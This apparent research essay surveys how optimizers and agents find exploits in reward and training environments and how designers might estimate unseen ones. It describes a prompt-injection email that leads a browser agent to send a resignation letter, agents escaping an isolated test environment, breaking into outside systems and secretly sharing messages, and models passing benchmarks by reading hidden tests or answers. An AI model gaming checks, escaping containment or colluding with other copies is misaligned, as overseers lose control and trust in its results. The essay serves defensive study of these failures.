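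However, a strategy that matches no fix isn't necessarily a loophole. The researchers call their measure the "Novel True Positive Rate", but a strategy qualifies as long as it is well formed, breaks no current rule and matches nothing in the answer key. The same lack of a match counts as an error when they calculate precision. They warn that novelty figures need feasibility checks, and their own ratings show why. On a scale from 1 to 4, an AI judge gave RL's strategies an average feasibility of 2.8 on the Historical systems, 2.2 on the Synthetic and 1.9 on the Fictional. The systems with the most apparent novelty thus had the least workable plans. (These averages cover all of RL's strategies, not only the unmatched ones.)

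Matching errors could also inflate the figures. Of the 50 pairs that the model labeled as not matching, people judged that four did match, an error rate of 8%. A strategy counts as new only if the model finds no match with any fix. With ten fixes and independent errors, the chance that at least one of ten "no match" labels is wrong would be:

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%

The real figure is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster on the same strategies and the test included broad strategies that match several fixes. But nobody manually checked the strategies that counted as new, and the 100 pairs included none from the Synthetic or Fictional systems, where the novelty figures are highest.

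An answer key also leaves out much of what people know. In an environment based on US drug patents, the policy's exploits led first to new rules resembling real reforms from 2003 and 2013, and then to rules resembling bills Congress hasn't passed. Liu and colleagues present the later rules as novel. Those rules are new compared with the enacted reforms, but the legislators who drafted the bills had already described the problem.

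It is also unclear whether the policy exploited the rules or the model that simulated them. Human annotators judged 89.8% of the simulator's readings of the plans reasonable. When the researchers asked the policy model which of two plans would score higher, it was right 53.7% of the time, little better than chance. They take this as evidence that the policy wasn't exploiting the simulator's preferences. The evidence is weak, because RL reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not the policy can predict the score.

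SocioHack doesn't test whether RL finds new classes of exploit. It uses ten types of loophole to design its Synthetic systems, such as exploiting a threshold or a conflict between two sets of rules, but doesn't sort the policy's discoveries by type. The 100-round runs hint that the number of exploits grew faster than the number of causes. Each run tried 600 plans, six per round, and found between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes. The later ones often kept the mechanism of an earlier exploit and changed the wording to satisfy the new rules.

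### A crowd of people against an automated search

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses for language models and directly compared human and machine attackers. Some of the defenses are meant to stop users from getting harmful answers, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. The targets were language models, not verifiers, but in both cases an attacker searches for an input that the designer did not anticipate.

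Their results also show that blocking a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defense is secure. One defense, MetaSecAlign, let through 2% of a standard set of known attacks, but when an automated search could adapt to the defense, 96% of its attacks succeeded. For two other defenses, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% to over 95%.

The researchers compared people with the automated search on 29 scenarios. In the search, one language model proposed an attack, another judged the result, and the most promising attempts guided the next proposals. The search made up to 800 attempts per scenario. The human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

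| Attacker | Scenarios beaten |
|---|---|
| All human participants together | 100% |
| Best individual who attempted every scenario | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |

People therefore did better in this setting, but the best individual beat the search by only about two scenarios. Two other people also attempted all 29 scenarios, and both did worse than the search.

The crowd got its perfect score collectively, since a scenario counted as beaten if any participant succeeded. The search was run only once per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have improved its results. The crowd was also searching on a large scale. In one challenge, 0.2% of submissions against a defended version of GPT-5 mini succeeded, which implies at least 400 submissions, allowing for rounding. The crowd's advantage may have come partly from its many starting points, whereas a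 single search builds on its own earlier attempts.

The model that proposed the attacks received feedback on which ones worked but wasn't trained on it, so the comparison doesn't include a policy in training. Nasr and colleagues trained a separate attacker with RL. It succeeded in 98% of attempts against one defense and 100% against two others, but people didn't attack any of those defenses. The study therefore shows that a crowd can beat an automated search, but it doesn't test whether a crowd can beat RL.

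The automated search found many inputs that beat defenses built to block known attacks, but the researchers noticed no strategy that was completely new to the research literature or the internet. They describe this as an impression "at a glance", not a systematic classification. It still fits a pattern of successful new inputs built on existing ideas.

People keep some advantage in coding environments too, where exploits found by people survived hardening more often than exploits found by agents. But the competition used models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which much stronger models have since replaced, so the ranking may no longer hold.

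### An attacker trained with reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker more like a policy in training. Atlas is a web browser with an AI agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI trained a language model with RL to find prompt injections that make the agent do something harmful. The attacker could test an attack in a simulator, read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, then revise the attack and test it again before submitting a final version.

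OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. It also says that a "new class" of attacks led to a security update for the browser. Of the studies that compare people and machines, this is the clearest report of an optimizer finding something human testers missed, and the only one that claims a new class of attacks.

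The report is difficult to assess because OpenAI doesn't say how many strategies were new, how many people took part in the campaign, how long they worked or what they missed. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it decided that a strategy was new or how it distinguished one class from another.

The attacker could also see the agent's full reasoning, which outside attackers can't because OpenAI doesn't disclose it to users. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the human testers could see it. If they couldn't, the comparison reflects differences in access as well as skill. Access can matter a great deal, as it did for the KernelBench exploit that only verifier-aware hackers found.

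OpenAI's published example is a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the user's resignation letter to the chief executive instead. Anyone threat modeling a browser agent would list emails that contain instructions, and OpenAI includes emails among the places where an agent may encounter such instructions. The attack may well have been a new instance of a known class. OpenAI doesn't say whether this example belongs to the class that prompted the update.

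Whether an exploit counts as new depends partly on how broad the existing classes are, as it did with BenchJack's. If "untrusted text changes what the agent does" is a single class, every prompt injection falls within it. OpenAI's claim is more plausible if the classes are narrow enough to suggest a specific defense.

### A listed class and an unlisted route

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

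OpenAI had considered the general class of failure. Its technical report says the environment's controls were meant to address uncontrolled outbound network activity, among other risks. The company wrote this after the incident, so hindsight may have affected the description. But this kind of failure had already happened before July. In May, agents in an earlier training run had gained internet access without permission, and an internal team had noticed such access that month.

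No reviewer could have listed the agents' specific route, because it depended on software flaws that nobody had known about. But a reviewer could have listed the broader risk that the software connecting the environment to the outside world might contain an unknown flaw, and asked what would stop an agent that found one. Listing that risk wasn't enough in this case, because the defenses against it failed.

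Communication between agents was harder to anticipate. OpenAI meant to keep these agents separate, but they found ways to exchange messages and share what they had learned. OpenAI doesn't include this among the risks it names for its network controls. A data flow diagram of a training environment usually shows one policy in one workspace, which makes it easy to forget that thousands of copies may be running at once. If the copies can share discoveries, their rollouts are no longer independent, and an exploit that one finds may quickly become available to the rest.

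SocioHack lists even this class of exploit. Its ten types of loophole, which Liu and colleagues took from earlier writing about institutions, include collusion between actors the rules assume to be independent. A reviewer with that list could have asked what happens if rollouts cooperate.

### More paths, new exploits and new classes

Optimizers try more paths than people in a full-scale training run, such as Xiaomi's in 2026, which had about 25,000 rollouts per step. But this advantage comes from the size of the run, and most of the experiments were much smaller. Qwen3-30B-A3B had 60 attempts at each SocioHack system in 2026, and the automated search of 2025 had at most 800 per scenario, while the human crowd made hundreds of submissions in at least one challenge. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about what the scale of a real training run adds.

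There is good evidence that optimizers and other AI attackers find exploits that a system's designers and testers didn't list. Xiaomi's hacker agent found routes to the answers that the team had missed in its cleanup. The attacker that OpenAI trained in 2025 from an unnamed frontier model found strategies that its human red-teaming campaign had not. OpenAI also describes an agent that had to recreate a software package. The agent found a previously unknown flaw in the testing interface, copied the original package and received a high reward. SocioHack's novelty figures are weaker evidence because nobody confirmed that the unmatched strategies would work.

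Optimizers also miss some exploits that people find. The SocioHack policy missed more than a third of the documented loopholes, and the automated search failed on 31% of the scenarios that the crowd beat. Lists written by people and lists produced by search each seem to contain exploits that the other lacks.

The evidence that optimizers find exploit classes nobody had listed is much weaker. OpenAI made the only direct claim, in December 2025, and gave neither a definition nor a count. The clearest cases of unlisted exploits have familiar causes. The agent that copied the software package found a new route to an answer within its reach, and reachable answers are one of BenchJack's eight classes. A reviewer could also have anticipated the loop in CoastRunners. Even the July 2026 incident, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable internal model, mostly fit a class that OpenAI had considered.

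OpenAI observes that most reward hacks are simple shortcuts, such as finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history, but that hacks become more complex as models become more capable. A complex exploit can still rely on the same weakness as a simple one, such as an unprotected answer reached through a longer chain of steps.

No study has yet tested conclusively whether optimizers find new classes of exploit. BenchJack's scan required each finding to have a label from its own list, SocioHack didn't classify what its policy found, and Nasr and colleagues checked only briefly. The lack of confirmed new classes is therefore only modest evidence that they are rare, particularly for models more capable than those in the published experiments.

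## Estimating the exploits nobody has found yet

Designers who list exploits by hand or with hacker agents have to decide when to stop. Xiaomi stopped screening its environments when its hack agent could no longer find a working exploit. Stopping there is natural, but it doesn't show how many exploits the agent missed or how often a policy would come across them.

To estimate undiscovered exploits, designers can borrow methods from biologists, who estimate how many fish live in a lake without counting them all, and from software testers, who estimate the chance of an unseen bug from the behavior they have already seen. All of these methods assume that whatever produces the sample stays the same.

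### Comparing two teams' lists

To count fish by capture-recapture, a biologist marks and releases one catch, then checks what share of a second catch carries marks. For exploits, two teams search the same environment separately and compare their lists. If they find n₁ and n₂ exploits, with m in common, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one team lists 20 exploits and a second lists 15, with 10 in common. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, so it seems to find about half of all exploits. Its 15 should then be about half the total, which would be about 30. Together the teams found 25 different exploits, so they missed about 5.

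The calculation assumes that the second team is as likely to find an exploit the first team missed as one the first team found. This is usually false when the teams have similar training. Suppose the environment contains another 40 exploits that depend on an operating system quirk neither team knows about. The two lists stay the same, so the estimate stays at 5 missed exploits when the real number is 45. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, and they can't be detected from the lists. Two hacker agents built on the same model probably share more blind spots than a person and an agent.

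Searchers whose methods differ too much cause the opposite error. In Austin's study, static analysis and automated testing each found hundreds of database flaws in OpenEMR but none in common, so the formula would divide by zero. Counting the flaws by cause instead of by location in the code would probably have made the two lists match. The teams have to decide what counts as the same exploit before they compare lists.

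### No exploits in 10,000 rollouts

A designer can also run the policy before training and count how many rollouts hack the verifier. Suppose she checks 10,000 and finds no hacks. If each rollout hacks with probability p, the chance of n clean rollouts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, she can rule out any p that makes this chance less than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n rollouts contain no hacks, the 95% upper limit on the hack rate is about 3/n, where the 3 is −ln 0.05 rounded up from 2.996. For 10,000 clean rollouts, the limit is 0.03%. At that rate, a training run of 750,000 rollouts would include about 225 hacks. Lowering the limit to one expected hack per training run would require 2.25 million clean rollouts, three times as many as the run itself.

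The rule gives the highest rate that fits the evidence, which may be far above the real one. An alternative is Laplace's rule of succession, which *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) describes as the classical answer for a program that has passed n tests. It puts the chance that the next test fails at 1/(n + 2), or about 0.01% here, which would mean 75 hacks in training. It assumes that every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible before testing.

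Both rules also assume that the rollouts are independent and that the designer would recognize a hack. If an exploit works on only one task, and the policy has attempted that task sixteen times without a hack, those rollouts rule out only rates above about 17% on that task. If the designer's detector catches 44% of hacks, as GPT-5.4 did when it was given an agent's actions but not its reasoning, the limit rises from 0.03% to about 0.07%, or 510 hacks in training.

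### Exploits seen exactly once

If some rollouts do contain exploits, the rarest ones carry information about those that haven't appeared yet. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to use it while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains. Let f₁ be the number of exploit types that appear exactly once in n rollouts. The Good-Turing estimate is:

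chance that the next rollout shows an unseen type ≈ f₁ / n

Exactly f₁ of the n rollouts contain an exploit type that appears in no other rollout. Each of these would have shown something new if it had come after the other n − 1. The next rollout comes after n rollouts instead of n − 1, so its chance of showing a new exploit type is about f₁/n.

If 5 exploit types each appear exactly once in 10,000 rollouts, the chance that the next rollout contains an unseen type is about 1 in 2,000. At that rate, about 375 of 750,000 training rollouts would contain types missing from the sample. Those rollouts could all contain the same type or hundreds of different ones.

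A related formula, called Chao1, estimates the number of unseen types from f₁ and f₂, the number of types that appear exactly twice:

unseen types ≈ f₁² / (2f₂)

With 5 types seen once and 2 seen twice, the estimate is 25/4, or about 6 undiscovered types. Böhme recommends treating such figures as lower bounds, because the search may be unable to reach some types until it chances on the right starting point.

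Good-Turing needs a larger sample than this example provides. A count of 5 could easily have been 2 or 10 by chance, which would put the estimate between 0.02% and 0.1%. If no type appears exactly once, the formula gives zero, which no finite sample can justify. The result also depends on how finely the designer divides exploits into types, since grouping similar exploits together leaves fewer types that appear only once.

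### How software testers use the estimate

Böhme applied these methods to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs for another program and checks for crashes. He compares this to the way an ecologist collects insects in a rainforest. Each input is an insect, and its species is the path it takes through the tested program's code.

This lets testers estimate the risk of bugs even when they haven't seen any. If no input has crashed the program, every kind of input that would crash it is among the species nobody has seen. The chance that the next input belongs to a new species is therefore an upper limit on the chance that it exposes a bug.

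Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it had fallen to 0.8 in a million. He also used Chao1, a statistical estimator, to estimate what share of the reachable paths the fuzzer had found.

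| Time | Paths found | Estimated share found | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4,944 | 77.6% | about 6,370 |
| 24 hours | about 5,100 | 97.9% | about 5,200 |
| 7 days | 5,392 | 99.7% | 5,408 |

The estimated totals were less steady than the shares suggest. The 12-hour estimate was almost 1,000 paths above the final one, and the 24-hour estimate was lower than the number of paths the fuzzer eventually found. In a larger test on six programs, Böhme found that the estimates became more accurate the longer the fuzzer ran.

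Testers can turn such figures into a stopping rule. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) gives the example of stopping when a fuzzer reaches fewer than 10 new branches of code in 15 minutes. A designer could similarly stop a hacker agent when 1,000 attempts produce fewer than a set number of new exploits.

The limit on risk covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate and bugs that the testing tool can detect. For a reinforcement learning environment, it would leave out any wrong patch that the designer's detector fails to flag.

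Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analyzed data from more than four years of computing time on almost 300 open-source programs. They found that each additional vulnerability takes exponentially more time to find, just as a collector finds the first few baseball cards quickly and the last few slowly. Twice as many machines can find the same bugs in half the time, but finding new bugs at a steady rate takes exponentially more machines.

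If exploits followed the same pattern, extra auditing would soon find few new ones, but so would extra attempts by an unchanging policy. If finding each further exploit required doubling the total number of rollouts, going from 10,000 rollouts to 750,000 would reveal only about six more, since a 75-fold increase is a little over six doublings. This would be fairly good news for designers if the policy stayed the same during training.

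### Why training breaks the estimates

The rule of three and Good-Turing describe the policy that produced the sample, but training changes that policy by reinforcing the exploits that work. The figure of 225 hacks is based on a constant rate, so training could produce more. If an exploit started at the 0.03% limit and its rate doubled with every update (an invented growth rate), more than half of all rollouts would use it after eleven updates.

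An exploit type that appears once in the sample may therefore not stay rare. Capture-recapture has a related problem because it assumes a fixed set of exploits. A policy that becomes better at programming may be able to carry out exploits that neither team could, and a repair may add code that the policy can attack.

Fuzzers have a milder version of this problem, which Böhme calls adaptive bias. When an input reaches a new path, AFL saves it and tries variations on it, so nearby paths become more likely. The chance of finding a particular error therefore rises during a run, and *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) develops estimators to account for this. Böhme argues that the bias fades as discoveries become rarer and the fuzzer's behavior stabilizes. But RL can keep amplifying an exploit long after the policy discovers it.

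Training can also make the estimates too high. If a policy learns to solve tasks honestly, it may use some exploits less often than it did at the start. The designer doesn't know in advance whether training will make a given exploit more or less frequent.

She can repeat the estimates during training. A step of 25,000 rollouts with no detected hacks would put an upper bound of about 0.012% on the hack rate in that step, again assuming her detector works. This gives her an early warning, but she would still need a model of training to predict the next step.

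### Predicting when a known exploit will take over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) built such a model for exploits that designers already know. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step in which at least half of the rollouts hack, and try to predict it before training begins.

The main test used 992 programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The instructions said that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but didn't show the function. The model could write its own version that passed any solution, and the verifier would accept the result.

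SimHack doesn't simulate the model's billions of parameters. For each task, it tracks the probability that a rollout is correct, a hack or something else:

1. Before training, the researchers sample the model's attempts at every task to estimate the starting probabilities.
2. The simulator draws a batch of imaginary rollouts from those probabilities, in the order and quantity that the planned training run would use.
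3. It raises or lowers the probabilities according to which rollouts earned reward. A hack on one task can make hacks on other tasks more likely.
4. It repeats this for every training step, then simulates the whole run again to get a range of possible onset times.

The researchers fitted the size of these effects to ten real runs of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. They then used the simulator to predict the onset for Qwen3-4B under eight training plans that weren't used in the fitting. The plans differed in task order, learning rate and number of rollouts per task. They ran each plan ten times to check the predictions.

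| Method | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across plans |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of each plan | 23.5% | 0.67 |

SimHack predicted the onset of hacking better than five real runs did, which shows how much training runs vary by chance. One plan had an error of exactly zero under both methods, probably because hacking never reached half of the rollouts and the researchers set the onset to the end of the run. Without that plan, SimHack's average error would be 12.9%.

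Deng and colleagues also found direct evidence for the changing-policy objection. The starting hack rate didn't determine when the onset of hacking came, and a model that hacked more before training could take much longer to reach it. Using more rollouts per task or putting easy tasks first made the onset earlier. With four new task orders chosen using SimHack, the onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders.

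The predictions require a lot of sampling. The researchers sampled each problem 1,024 times to estimate the starting probabilities, or about a million rollouts in total, while an average run in their dataset had only about 59,000. A designer can reuse the sample for every plan that starts from the same model, so the sampling is most worthwhile when there are many plans to compare.

SimHack also needs a detector for the known exploit and reference runs in which that exploit appears. The researchers tested one other loophole, which let models memorize the example answers. SimHack can help a designer who knows about an exploit but can't remove it. It doesn't estimate how many other exploits the environment contains.

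### Forecasting rare behavior from the worst cases

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. A model might refuse a harmful request almost every time but comply once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers estimated the probability of compliance for each request in a test set, then used the highest estimates to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

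"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" found that the logarithm of the highest probability that any request produces the unwanted behavior tends to follow a power law in the number of requests. As an invented example, suppose the request most likely to produce the behavior does so once in 10⁴ attempts among 100 requests, and once in 10³ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase, the highest probability will be about 1 in 10²·²⁵, or 1 in 180, among 10,000 requests and about 1 in 49 among 100,000. The paper fits the trend to the ten highest probabilities in its test set.

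In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts of the worst of up to 90,000 requests used at most 1,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 34% were too low. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

A designer could treat each task as a request and forecast the highest hack rate among 1,376 tasks from a sample of 100. This would help with exploits that are rare on most tasks but common on a few, which an overall hack rate can hide. But Jones and colleagues study a behavior they have already defined, in a model that doesn't change. They also assume that the larger set of requests comes from the same source as the test set, and say they haven't studied cases where it doesn't.

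### Auditing passes and repairing the tasks

A designer can examine what models did in an environment instead of estimating what it might allow. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) audited 3,810 passing attempts from five benchmarks. A program searched the record of each attempt for warning signs, such as commands that read a project's history. One AI judge then labeled the attempt, a second challenged the label, and a third settled disagreements.

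They call a pass "unearned" if it doesn't reflect the ability the task is meant to test. They call it a violation only if the record also shows a specific trick, evidence that the model chose it knowingly, and a connection to the grade. Two of the researchers independently labeled 39 attempts and agreed on 31. The AI judges agreed with them on all 31, but those were presumably the clearest cases.

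On SWE-bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a violation was 24% for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5, 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 96 tasks, and Luo and colleagues put the upper limit on its rate at 3.85%. The rule of three gives about 3%, and the two figures differ mostly because Luo and colleagues use a two-sided interval.

Even a correct limit for Astra would be a poor guide to other models. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 71 of 104 tasks in the same collection, so a designer who tested only Astra could easily have thought the tasks were sound. However, the models didn't all have the same access to the internet and project history, so the difference in results may not come entirely from the models themselves.

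Capture-recapture can also be tried on their counts, with two models as the teams. Among 49 tasks that both models passed, Opus 4.7 exploited 12 and Fable 5 exploited 36, with 11 in common. The formula gives 12 × 36 / 11, or about 39 exploitable tasks, of which the models had found 37. GPT-5.1 Codex exploited 2 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 71, with only 1 in common, so the formula gives 142 exploitable tasks out of 104, which is impossible. The formula is unreliable when the overlap is small, and the two searchers' shared blind spots are a further source of error.

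Luo and colleagues then repaired three tasks and audited new attempts by the same standard. They distinguish closing a route, after which the recorded exploit no longer works, from closing a channel, after which no new attempt reaches the same information by any route. In one task, models had to build a description of a robot. Three models had downloaded the answer, each from a different place, so the researchers cut off internet access rather than block individual addresses. Each model then made three new attempts, and the only one that passed was a legitimate solution by Fable 5.

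In another task, the researchers removed the reference solution from the project's history. This blocked the recorded exploit, but a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the container, and a model read it in one of seven new attempts. After deleting the copy, they ran two models again, with up to four attempts each, and neither reached the protected information.

New attempts revealed a route that replaying the old exploit had missed, but so few attempts can't show that no route remains. If the last repair had not worked and each attempt still had a 1 in 7 chance of reaching the information, all eight attempts would have failed about 29% of the time.
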